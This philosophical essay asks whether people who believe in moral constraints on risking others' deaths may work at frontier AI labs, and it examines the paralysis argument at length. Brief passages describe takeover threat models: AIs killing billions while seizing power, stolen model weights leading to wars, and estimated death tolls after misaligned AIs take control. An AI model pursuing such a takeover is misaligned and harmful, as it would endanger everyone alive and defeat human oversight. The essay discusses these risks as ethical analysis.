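# The paralysis argument and the ethics of working at a frontier AI lab

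## The objection and where it came from

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI systems. Some of their employees believe that these systems could one day kill much or all of humanity. Whether someone with that belief may take such a job depends partly on what makes an act wrong. Consequentialists think that only the value of outcomes matters, so they ask whether taking the job can be expected to make the world better or worse. Non-consequentialists think that other things matter too, and some hold that it is wrong to expose others to a risk of death even for the sake of greater benefits. The objection is that people who hold this view about risk cannot consistently work at a frontier lab.

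One reply is that the objection proves too much. MacAskill and Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that standard constraints on doing harm, together with the long-run effects of everyday actions, imply that we should do as little as possible. If a moral theory forbids nearly everything, it is unsurprising that it forbids a job at Anthropic, and the fault may lie in the theory.

### The exchange of 2024

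The objection and this reply to it both appeared in the comments on Sam Bowman's *The Checklist*, an essay dated 3 September 2024. Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set out what he thought the company, or a developer in a similar position, would have to accomplish for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He said that nothing in the essay committed Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of its major points. A small part of the essay dealt with AI welfare, meaning the interests that AI systems might turn out to have.

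A commenter who calls himself Zach used the occasion to criticize Anthropic's attitude to AI welfare at length. Anthropic buys carbon offsets to be carbon-neutral, and he feared that it would approach AI suffering with the same wish for purity, focusing more on the harm it caused than on the net good it could do. Staff he had heard on the subject seemed to find it unacceptable to take even a 1% or 5% risk of accidentally creating suffering worse than that of a million, or a billion, miserable human lives.

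He thought this misjudged the relative stakes. Work on AI welfare that improved the long-run future could, on some accounts, be worth far more than 10^60 happy human lives. On that figure, improving the odds of such a future by one part in 10^50 would be worth 10^10 happy lives, ten times the number of miserable lives in the larger of the two accidents. Devoting labour and money to short-term AI welfare, and delaying deployments for it, would make Anthropic less competitive and slightly worse on safety, and so raise the chance of a catastrophe. His advice was to "shut up and multiply", a slogan for deciding by expected value.

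One reply to *The Checklist* defended the staff. Its writer thought that only a committed consequentialist whose concern grows in strict proportion to the number affected could disagree with them. The writer argued that most of us would find it unacceptable for the company to risk torturing a million people, and that the example stipulates that AI suffering is equivalent to human suffering. The writer added a case from 1944, when Norwegian saboteurs attacked a German shipment of heavy water to stop the Nazi nuclear programme. They made a reasonable effort to limit casualties, but fourteen civilians died. The writer would not have been alarmed to learn that the planners talked constantly about sparing civilians, provided that someone kept the main goal in mind.

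Then came the objection. People who have "a non-consequentialist aversion for risk of causing damage", one comment ran, should have other problems with working for Anthropic, because the company is probably responsible for more than a million deaths of people now alive, in expectation. Someone asked how a million deaths would come about. The answer gave three routes:

- Anthropic builds AIs that kill billions of people while taking over.
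- Thieves take its algorithmic secrets, and other developers then build AIs that do the same.
- Thieves take its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and huge AI-enabled wars follow.

One commenter replied to the objection, "This is just the paralysis argument." The commenter added in brackets that perhaps any sophisticated non-consequentialist has to find a way around that argument anyway, or perhaps it shows that non-consequentialism is unappealing. Another commenter mostly agreed but found the argument a bit stronger than usual in this case. The first commenter later added a note arguing that it is weaker here, because most Anthropic employees do not cause the possible deaths and only participate in a process that might cause them.

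Nobody explained why the case against Anthropic should be stronger than the usual paralysis argument. A possible reason is that an Anthropic employee can describe how the deaths might come about, while someone who drives to the shops usually cannot. Nor did anyone explain why participating in harm should be so much better than causing it. Another commenter seemed to doubt that it is. Reading Anthropic's publications, this person pictured armed men beside a heap of bodies, with the most honest of the men protesting that he shot nobody and only watched. The commenter wanted Anthropic to do more about the dangers of other companies' AI, so the image was a complaint about omissions, but it also illustrates what is uncomfortable about the defence that one only took part.

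### Constraints and expected deaths

A constraint morally forbids a kind of act even when the act would have the better outcome. The textbook case is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the surgeon must not do it. A simple consequentialist has to explain this by pointing to some further bad effect, such as the collapse of trust in hospitals. A non-consequentialist can say that killing the patient is wrong even if nobody finds out and the five live happily. Non-consequentialists usually care a great deal about outcomes, and deny only that outcomes are all that counts.

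The surgeon's victim is certain to die, whereas an AI developer, even on the most pessimistic view, does something that only might kill people. The objection therefore needs a constraint on *risking* death as well as one on killing. Such risks can be measured in expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results. A plant with a 1% chance of an accident that would kill a thousand people accounts for ten expected deaths, even if no possible outcome involves exactly ten.

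Someone can think Anthropic is very unlikely to cause a disaster and still arrive at the commenter's figure of a million expected deaths. About eight billion people are alive. If the only danger were an event that killed all of them, a one in 8,000 chance that Anthropic caused it would yield a million expected deaths. If the event killed two billion, the chance would have to be one in 2,000.

All three routes to catastrophe involve Anthropic's own activity, so the number is a count of *gross* expected deaths. The *net* figure also depends on how many people would die if the company did not exist or stopped work. It could be lower, or even negative if Anthropic makes a catastrophe caused by others less likely. A consequentialist cares about the net figure, along with every other good and bad effect. It is much less clear which figure should trouble someone who believes in a constraint, since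 the surgeon's net figure is minus four and that does not excuse him.

### The objection in steps

The comment that raised the objection was two sentences long. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The lab's work carries a foreseeable chance of mass death.
2. It is wrong to impose such a risk on people without their consent, even for the sake of greater benefits.
3. Whoever works at the lab takes part in imposing the risk.
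4. It is wrong to take part in a grave wrong.
5. So no one may work at the lab.

Premises (1) and (2) imply that the lab acts wrongly, on the natural assumption that the eight billion people it puts at risk have not consented. Premises (3) and (4) extend this conclusion from the lab to the individual employee. They are needed because an employee who writes training code or keeps the accounts does not by herself impose a risk on eight billion people. She may instead be complicit, meaning that she is responsible for a wrong others commit because she contributes to it or participates in it. The argument also assumes that the wrong in (2) is grave enough for (4) to apply, which few will dispute given a possible death toll in the billions.

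Only premise (1) is a purely factual claim. Premise (2) is a constraint, and consequentialists reject it because "even for the sake of greater benefits" rules out the one consideration they think decisive. Premise (3) is partly a claim about what employees do and partly a moral claim, since the facts alone don't settle whether a cook in the company canteen takes part in imposing a risk of extinction. Premise (4) seems the least objectionable, but it is also the vaguest, because people take part in wrongs to very different degrees.

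The premises don't distinguish engineers who make models more capable from researchers who try to make them safe, so (5) covers Bowman's own group along with everyone else. A defender could narrow (3) to people whose work adds to the danger, and (5) would then cover only them.

The commenter was addressing people who hold something like (2) and who worry on that ground about small risks of AI suffering, and said that they ought to worry far more about the rest of what Anthropic does. The commenter did not assert (2) or tell anyone to resign. People who hold (2) can meet this challenge to their consistency by giving up the job, giving up (2), or finding a fault in one of the other premises. The two short answers in the thread address different parts of the argument. Someone who calls the objection "just the paralysis argument" is saying that (2), or the wider view of harm behind it, leads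 to absurd results wherever it is applied. The remark about participating casts doubt on (3) and (4) but not on (2).

Some people find most of these premises compelling and take the job anyway. Joe Carlsmith, who spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wrote extensively about AI risk there, explained his reasons when he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He gives a double-digit probability that technology from companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future, and he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction. He writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the danger of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that the only viable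 justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

That amounts to accepting (1) without reservation and much of (2). Yet Carlsmith denies that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in the world as it is, which suggests that he thinks the wrong in (2) depends on what other developers would do. He also denies that whether a company is good settles whether someone should work there. He knows people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful on balance, and he thinks they are right to work there, both on deontological grounds and because of the expected effects. ("Deontological" describes moral views that include duties and constraints.) He therefore directly denies that (5) follows from the institution being bad. By itself this is a judgement about cases, and a critic will want to know how those cases differ from ordinary complicity.

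### Coxon's resignation

Two years after the exchange, the question reached a much larger audience. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier times since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same.

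"Gambling with our lives" is close to premise (2) in everyday language. We mostly let people gamble with their own lives, so the complaint is about gambling with other people's. The Next Web adds that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He also held that private companies should not decide on their own to develop this kind of capability, which is close to the point about consent.

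In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His complaint therefore rests on a forecast rather than a report of misconduct. If (2) is true, this does not weaken the complaint, because an act can violate a constraint on imposing risk before anyone has come to harm. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. This makes it hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value for his own gain, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

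He also asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start a superintelligent training run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He ended the appeal, quoted in Fortune (2026), by asking whether researchers should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took him to be asking other employees to follow his lead. But he asked for less than (5), since a researcher could do what he asked by staying and demanding different conditions. Many had already done something similar in July 2026, when staff across the leading AI companies signed a petition for means to slow AI development deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* gives the number of signatories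 as more than 1,100, and Nolan as more than 1,300.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic replied publicly, and both largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less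 responsible" competitors.

This figure is limited evidence for premise (1). As The Next Web rightly cautions, it is Hubinger's own estimate and not Anthropic's, and nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. The Next Web adds that many researchers worth taking seriously would give a much smaller number, and that others think the danger is practically nil. But Hubinger is not an outlier. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

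His estimate also covers AI built by anyone. A 10% chance that everyone alive today dies comes to 800 million expected deaths, but one cannot simply attribute these to Anthropic. Still, premise (1) would hold at a probability far below 10%. If Anthropic's share of the danger were one part in 800, it would account for one million expected deaths, which is the commenter's figure. The premise therefore holds whether the chance is 10% or 1%, and only people who think it is practically zero can deny it.

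Cal Newport, a computer scientist, comes close to being one of them. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he does not believe that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence, though he expects them to do a great deal of lesser harm. Still, he is much angrier at the companies than Hubinger is, partly because people at Anthropic keep building something that *they* believe could kill everyone. If he is right to be angry about that, a version of the objection survives even if (1) is false, since it may be wrong to knowingly take what one believes is a terrible risk with other people's lives, whether or not the risk is real. Newport overstates his case when he writes that the Anthropic staff declared they had no interest in stopping, since neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration.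 Hubinger and Marks publicly granted something very like (1) while keeping their jobs, so if they think it is permissible to stay, they must reject (2), (3) or (4).

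## The original argument about everyday actions

The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen first set out the paralysis argument in a September 2019 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute. Four months later, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a podcast interview about it, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*. The journal *Philosophers' Imprint* published *The Paralysis Argument* in 2021, with Mogensen now the first author.

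The abstracts of the two versions contain the same argument and the same best response to it. The later abstract adds the word "absurdly" to the claim that constraints on doing harm entail that we should try to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen had intended the argument as a reductio from the start, deriving a conclusion that almost nobody can accept in order to cast doubt on the principles behind it. They mention a precedent in the most devout Jains, who take extraordinary care not to harm any living thing and whose ideal death is to sit motionless until they starve, but they don't defend that practice.

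MacAskill and Mogensen start from an older objection to consequentialism. James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialists are clueless about the value of what they do, because most of the effects of any act lie in a future that nobody can foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen think non-consequentialists are worse off. A consequentialist who knows nothing about an act's distant effects can treat the unknown harms and benefits as cancelling out, but they do not cancel out for someone who gives harms more weight than benefits.

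### What a drive to the shop does

Suppose you drive to the supermarket to buy milk. You delay some drivers by a second or two and let others through a little sooner. A few of these people were going to conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculate contains about 200 million sperm, so a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilizes the egg. Derek Parfit argued that if your parents had not conceived a child at about the time they did, you would never have existed. If he was right, your trip can bring one person into existence in place of another.

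That person will later delay other drivers, and so will their children. Each generation will include more people who would not have existed if you had stayed at home, and everything they do is partly an effect of your trip.

*The Paralysis Argument* assumes that the average person has one child, and estimates on that basis that an action has probably changed a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives. This number seems far too high. A life of eighty years contains about 29,000 days, so on the same assumption an action that affects 29,000 days changes one conception on average. The lower number helps the argument, since it means a single trip is more likely to change a conception. In any case, MacAskill and Mogensen concede that some drives to the supermarket change nobody's identity, and they need only a significant risk that a given drive does.

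Some of the people who exist because of your trip will kill someone. American motorists have three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents involve a death, so each additional motorist has about a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident. But these people also take the place of others, some of whom would have caused fatal accidents. Your trip therefore prevents deaths as well as causing them, and you have no reason to expect it to prevent more than it causes, or fewer. The numbers of deaths caused and prevented both grow over time. MacAskill and Mogensen think they may reach the thousands or perhaps the millions, given that the Earth should support complex life for roughly another billion years.

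Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had already reached a similar conclusion using chaos theory, the study of systems in which a tiny disturbance can lead to a very different outcome. He imagines a hermit who tends his garden with as little effort as possible and otherwise rests. Even the hermit makes millions of small movements over a lifetime, and some of them will almost certainly help to cause or prevent something as destructive as a tornado. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring, because systems that are not chaotic can also be sensitive to small changes, and chaotic ones are sometimes quite stable on a large scale. Their own argument from conceptions is easier to follow and does not depend on any view about the weather.

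### Doing harm, allowing harm and doing good

This becomes a moral problem only given certain moral principles. The best known of these is the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. Southan's example in *Summary* is that knocking someone into a lake, where she drowns, is worse than letting someone drown who is in the lake through no act of yours.

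The doctrine of doing and allowing does not cover everything that non-consequentialists want to say about harm. In Rescue, a case from Philippa Foot, you are driving a jeep to a beach where the tide is about to drown five people. The only path that will get you there in time is narrow, and someone walking on it cannot get out of your way. Most people think you must not drive on. The doctrine seems to explain this, because driving on would kill one person and stopping would only let five people die. But Shelly Kagan noticed that driving on would also actively save the five. To rule it out, one must compare doing harm with doing good as well as with allowing harm.

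MacAskill and Mogensen therefore add the harm–benefit asymmetry, the claim that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons for giving an equal benefit. This is why saving five people cannot make up for running over one.

A non-consequentialist might reply that bringing about a benefit counts for more than allowing one, by just as much as doing harm counts for more than allowing it. The lives you save by driving to the shop would then get extra weight too, and the argument would fail.

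MacAskill and Mogensen use a case called Medicine against this idea. You have the only vial of a drug and can save one person with it. Somebody else could use the vial to save five people whom you cannot reach. Clearly you should let the other person have it. Yet if benefits mirrored harms, you should keep it. In Rescue, the reason against killing one person outweighs the reason against letting five die. By the same measure, your reason to save one person yourself would outweigh your reason to let somebody else save five.

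MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that, other things being equal, there is no more reason to give a benefit than to allow one. The Medicine case does not quite establish this, since handing over the vial would still be right even if saving someone yourself counted for slightly more. But they don't need the stronger claim. The argument works as long as any extra reason to do good rather than allow it is weaker than the extra reason not to do harm rather than allow it.

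### The Dice of Fortuna

These principles concern harms and benefits that actually occur, but a driver doesn't know what will occur. To apply the principles under this uncertainty, MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a method from Seth Lazar. You rank an act's possible outcomes by how strongly your moral reasons favour each, assign numbers to the ranking, and average them, weighted by probability. The calculation is the same as for expected value, but the numbers reflect a non-consequentialist's priorities. In Rescue, for example, killing one person to save five ranks below letting the five die.

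MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the result with a pair of enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna, sealed in a box. You know that the faces have numbers on them, but not what the numbers are or how many faces there are. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar. If the roll is below the average, it saves someone's life; otherwise, someone dies. They think it is clear that, on standard non-consequentialist views, you should not shake the box.

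As described, the gamble is not quite even. Two ordinary dice have an average total of 7, and only 15 of the 36 possible rolls come out lower, so rolling them is more likely to kill than to save, and a consequentialist should leave them alone too. An easy fix is to have a roll of exactly 7 do nothing, which makes the odds of killing and saving equal.

Suppose that a harm you do weighs 2 and a benefit weighs 1. A roll that is equally likely to save or kill someone then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, while leaving the box alone scores 0. A hundred rolls score −50, although on average they save as many people as they kill. A hundred dollars is not enough to change the verdict against rolling.

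Driving to the shop is like rolling the dice many times. One difference is that people also die and escape death if you stay at home, but in that case you only allow these outcomes.

| | Harm | Benefit | Score of an even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| You bring it about | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| You allow it | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both rows would come to zero if doing harm were no worse than allowing it, or if a benefit you brought about also weighed 2. Medicine rules out the second possibility.

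A weight of 2 is lenient on the driver, since it would even permit running over the walker in Rescue, where the five lives saved would outweigh a harm of 2. To forbid that, a harm must weigh more than 5, and at a weight of 6 each even gamble scores −2.5. But the argument does not depend on a heavy weight, because even at 1.1 each gamble scores −0.05, and a million of them score −50,000.

Unforeseeable effects can outweigh even a large foreseeable benefit. Milk is worth very little on this scale, but suppose you drive out to save a child's life, which scores +1 for certain. At a weight of 2, two even gambles cancel that benefit, and a third makes the trip worse than staying at home. MacAskill and Mogensen think the unforeseeable effects matter even more in such a case, because the child may have children and grandchildren who would never otherwise have lived, and all of them will affect other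 people.

The argument therefore implies that you should try to ensure that you only allow the consequences of your behaviour and do not bring them about. In principle you could do this and still keep busy, as most of us lead very active lives while allowing distant children to die of preventable causes. But it is hard to see how you could be active without bringing about a great deal. You could do as you please in a bomb shelter in Utah without disturbing anybody, but you would first have to buy it, stock it with food and travel there, which the argument rules out.

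### Objections that fail, and one that nearly works

Lenman offered non-consequentialists a way to avoid this problem. He thought agents should ordinarily not be morally concerned with effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. In his view, we should try to live virtuously and with mutual respect, without chasing good results we cannot predict.

MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects in the right place. It would be reckless to ignore every effect that is less than certain. They also argue against ignoring effects whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. In their example, you are about to press a button that gives you a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If you then learn that it would kill a million people with the same probability, you should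 obviously reconsider. So the threshold has to depend on the size of the harm, which amounts to weighing probability against badness, as Lazar's method already does. Nye adds that a threshold would not help anyway, because someone who keeps herself alive for decades is almost certain to cause harm eventually.

The button case refutes a fixed threshold, but not everything Lenman might have meant. You have good reason to believe that pressing the button can kill, and no comparable reason to worry about leaving it alone. But the driver's evidence is evenly balanced between going out and staying in. One could ignore distant effects for that reason, however likely it is that some are bad.

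Another objection concerns what counts as doing harm. On Fiona Woollard's account, you do harm only if an unbroken chain of suitable facts connects your behaviour to the injury. Facts about what is the case are usually suitable, but facts about what is absent are suitable only in certain conditions. An unsuitable fact breaks the chain, which can mean that you allowed the harm rather than did it. The chain from your trip to a car crash in three hundred years is so long that it seems likely to contain at least one unsuitable fact.

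In reply, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an illusionist with a huge box containing millions of mechanisms. He says he does not know how it works, but if you press the button on top, the machine will run and the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it and she dies, you have certainly done harm, however complicated the mechanism. They admit that they do not know which step in the objection goes wrong. The case does establish that a complicated mechanism is no excuse. But pressing the button also makes a particular person's death almost certain, which driving to the shop for milk does not.

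MacAskill and Mogensen also hold that you are still responsible for harm that comes about through other people's free choices, as a trader is when he sells arms to a murderous dictator.

The non-identity problem raises a different doubt. On a common account of harm, an act harms you only if you would have been better off without it, which requires that you would have existed without it. If my trip to the shop is one of the causes of your existence, it cannot have harmed you, provided your life is worth living. As generations pass, more and more people owe their existence to the trip, so the number of people it could harm should shrink towards zero.

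MacAskill and Mogensen point out that many philosophers reject this account of harm, non-consequentialists more often than others. They reply to those who accept it that the crash victims they have in mind are mostly people who would have existed anyway, but who collide with someone who would not have. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the trip affects also owes their existence to it. This seems right, and the harm from several centuries of road accidents is more than enough to outweigh the benefit of buying a carton of milk. But on this account of harm, the argument can no longer rely on a billion years of consequences.

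"The Paralysis Argument" seems most tentative about whether staying still is a way of allowing things to happen. Suppose an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, you do not merely allow her to die. Jonathan Bennett, who devised the case, explained it by considering all the ways you could have moved. On his theory, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out the vast majority of those ways. If a less specific fact is enough, such as the fact that you did not throw a rope, you only allow it. Your stillness is not usually needed to explain what happens, but it is in the earthquake case, because almost any movement would have let the victim breathe.

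By Bennett's test, someone who hears the paralysis argument and sits down for good makes the future that follows happen, just as a driver does. That future would not have happened if she had got up, or perhaps even if she had waved. She would then have no reason to prefer sitting still to driving.

One of MacAskill and Mogensen's two responses is that she might make the whole future happen without making any part of it happen. Suppose sitting still leads to three events, and each alternative leads to two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event would then have occurred under two thirds of the alternatives, so her stillness is needed to explain only why all three occurred together, not why any one of them did. They admit that this is hard to grasp.

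It also fits badly with the first part of their argument. If a few milliseconds decide which child a couple conceives, then any particular person in the distant future would probably exist under only a tiny fraction of the ways the agent could have moved. So the agent's stillness would be needed to explain that person's existence after all.

Their other point is stronger. Many philosophers reject Bennett's theory because it implies that a person can kill someone by keeping still. In one well-known case, Henry is lying in a sealed room, and if he stays where he is, some electric dust will settle, close a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. It sounds wrong to say that Henry kills Bill by lying there. Warren Quinn added five people who are falling from a great height and will survive only if Henry keeps a net exactly where it is. Quinn thought that Henry may keep still to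 save them, even though Bill dies, and MacAskill and Mogensen agree. It would normally be wrong to *kill* one person to save five, so keeping still must count as allowing Bill to die, or at least be morally much like it.

They remain unsure what makes the earthquake case special, so they are not totally confident that the argument recommends stillness. But they think that if it doesn't, it recommends something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan, which would work just as well for the reductio.

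### Escaping paralysis

The argument so far concerns actions whose distant effects are a matter of pure chance. MacAskill and Mogensen make an exception for people who are trying to improve the distant future, for example by preventing an engineered pandemic that could wipe out humanity. The good these people aim at is also long-term, so unforeseeable long-term harms do not automatically outweigh it.

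In an invented example, your life sets off a million gambles, each equally likely to save or end one life, and harms count twice as much as benefits. You would then need another 500,000 lives' worth of benefit to do as well as someone who sits still. Few doctors will save that many people. But if you reduced by one in 16,000 the probability of a pandemic that would kill all eight billion people alive, you would save 500,000 lives in expectation, not counting people who haven't been born.

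The exception covers only actions that serve the goal. In the authors' words, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Even a trip to the cinema would have to be justified by helping you work better afterwards.

Moderate non-consequentialists will find it hard to accept that the only alternative to paralysis is a life of service to future generations. They often object that consequentialism asks too much of us, and hold that morality should leave us free to pursue our own projects once we have met our obligations. They can no longer make that objection if avoiding paralysis requires such a life. MacAskill and Mogensen have never seen much merit in the objection. Their own doubts about consequentialism concern its lack of constraints, and a non-consequentialist who avoids paralysis in the way they propose can still accept constraints.

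Nye applies the argument even to people who work as hard as they can in highly paid jobs and give their earnings to charities like Oxfam. They might save hundreds or thousands of lives, but he expects them to kill far more people through the unpredictable effects of their actions, and a plausible constraint would not allow the lives saved to make up for the deaths. He concludes that there are no constraints of this kind. However, he does not consider benefits on the scale of preventing extinction.

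One critic argues that even those benefits would not help, because making humanity more likely to survive also makes it more likely to survive in a terrible condition, with suffering on an astronomical scale. If harms weigh much more heavily than benefits, that possibility should count decisively against helping humanity survive.

How serious this is depends on how much more harms weigh than benefits. If they weigh just over five times as much, which is enough to forbid driving on in Rescue, a wonderful future would have to be just over five times as likely as an equally terrible one. Plenty of people think it is. If harms weigh a thousand times as much, few people will think a wonderful future is likely enough, and the critic is probably right. But someone who gives harms that much weight could still improve the long-run future by working to make terrible futures less likely.

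The same critic argues that non-consequentialists do not believe in such a strong asymmetry anyway. Having a child sets off the same endless chain of harms and benefits as delaying someone else's conception. Hardly any non-consequentialists think having children is wrong, and they have thought about it carefully for generations. So they must believe the benefits can make up for the harms, and they can say the same about going to the shop.

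This argument relies heavily on the judgement of the people whose principles are in question, who may never have considered the distant effects of having children. The critic admits that the argument does not identify which premise is faulty, and suggests that the benefits in most people's lives may vastly outnumber the harms.

Counting harm you cause twice as heavily as harm you allow would help less than it seems to. Suppose your trip causes ten benefits and one harm, which scores 10 − 2, or 8. If you stay at home, different people are born and you allow ten benefits and one harm, which scores 10 − 1, or 9. Staying at home still scores higher. The suggestion works only for someone who thinks an act can be permissible without being the best option, as long as its good sufficiently outweighs its harm. Many non-consequentialists think so, but they would have to explain why the freedom to choose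 a less good option survives when the reason for staying at home is a reason against killing people, since that is usually where they say this freedom ends.

### Narrower constraints

The constraint may apply only to some of the harms we cause. In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that non-consequentialists rely on the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, harm you intend, as a goal or as a means, is harder to justify than harm you merely foresee. People who buy milk don't intend a car crash in the next century, or use one to get what they want. The crash would count only as a side effect, so the benefits could justify it simply by outweighing it.

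Double effect avoids paralysis, but it does not condemn driving on in Rescue. You do not intend the walker's death there either, since you would be glad if the path were empty. Chappell guesses that most non-consequentialists want to condemn driving on. If so, they need a principle stronger than double effect.

Nye had already attacked the idea that only intended harm matters. In one of his cases, you can save five people dying of organ failure either by taking the organs of one healthy person or by driving drugs to the five and running over four people trapped in the road. If the constraint covers only intended harm, you should run over the four. Nye calls this a "preposterously narcissistic" reason to kill three additional people. He also notes that a surgeon does not, strictly speaking, intend the donor's death, because the transplant would work just as well if the donor survived. The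 constraint, read literally, would therefore permit the transplant, which it is supposed to forbid.

Even if one combines a strong constraint on intended harm with a weaker one on side effects, as Quinn did, the weaker one is enough to bring back paralysis, because any extra weight adds up over a million gambles.

A reader of Chappell's post proposed that a harm should count for less the longer the causal chain leading to it. Chappell replied that this would discount too much in the case of the illusionist's box. Nye's examples count even more strongly against the proposal. In one, you can stop a dictator from shooting five people either by shooting one innocent person yourself or by pressing a button that picks four people from a database of everyone in the world and sends robots to kill them. It would be grotesque to choose the button on the grounds that its victims are far away and you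 will never know their names.

Chappell suspects that our intuitions about constraints depend mostly on how vividly we notice the victim. We can see the walker on the path, but not the unknown person who dies in a crash in 2350. He thinks that if vividness is a poor reason to care more about one death than another, the constraint protecting the walker may have no better basis. This is a good challenge to non-consequentialists, but it succeeds only if nothing else distinguishes the two victims.

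The two cases also differ in risk. Driving on makes it almost certain that the walker will die. On the evidence you have, driving to the shop does not make any given person more likely to die in 2350, because you are as likely to prevent that death as to cause it. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, bases a reply on this difference. Her doctoral thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), had defended the doctrine of doing and allowing as a practical guide to long-term decisions. In the later article she argues that, as an exception to the doctrine, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if the act raises nobody's risk of harm ex ante (as judged before the outcome is known).

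In the table's terms, every harm then has a weight of 1 when the risks are evenly balanced. Going out and staying in both score zero, so you may go and get your milk. The constraint still protects the walker in Rescue, and it also protects the illusionist's victim. It forbids you to send the robots, because pressing the button slightly raises the risk of death for everyone in the database.

A story about a bank robber makes the exception more attractive. You cut him off in traffic without knowing who he is, and he arrives at the bank a few minutes late. The robbery would have gone differently without you, yet you have not harmed the people in the bank in any sense that matters morally. Defenders of the paralysis argument can reply that these people would have been robbed anyway, whereas the crash victims might have lived. In a second version, then, the robber shoots a customer who would not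 yet have been there if he had come on time. It still seems odd to say that you broke a constraint on killing, because when you cut him off, the delay was as likely to save a customer as to lead to one's death.

Unruh's reply is the best of these, because it blocks the argument without giving up the verdict in Rescue. But suppose the Dice of Fortuna pick both the person who dies and the person who is saved at random, so that nobody's overall chance of dying changes. Her exception then seems to allow you to roll them for a dollar, which many people will find repugnant. MacAskill and Mogensen also reject the closely related defence that an act is justified if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Their counterexample is an ambulance designed to run over a pedestrian whenever that saves more of its passengers. Unruh's exception also doesn't cover ordinary, foreseeable dangers. When you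 go to the supermarket, you slightly raise the chance that a pedestrian on your route will die today, and the constraint still applies in full to that risk.

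## When it is wrong to expose people to a risk of death

People can foresee how the danger from a frontier lab might come about, so it is more like the danger your driving poses to a pedestrian today than like a crash it leads to in 2350. Puzzles about unforeseeable effects therefore matter less here than the older question of how large a foreseeable risk of death one may impose on people, and for the sake of what. Premises (1) and (2) are about the lab itself, so the agent in what follows is the company, not any of its employees.

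### How likely, and how many deaths

Premise (1) requires only a small risk, since a lab with a one in 8,000 (0.0125%) chance of killing everyone accounts for a million expected deaths. A single lab would still reach that threshold if the 5% given by the typical respondent in the AI Impacts survey were forty times too high and the lab were responsible for only a tenth of the remaining risk.

How many people would die is a separate question from how likely a disaster is. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs, meaning systems that go badly against their developers' intentions, had already seized effectively all power, the expected death toll would be about half of the people now alive, and literal human extinction would be about 25% likely.

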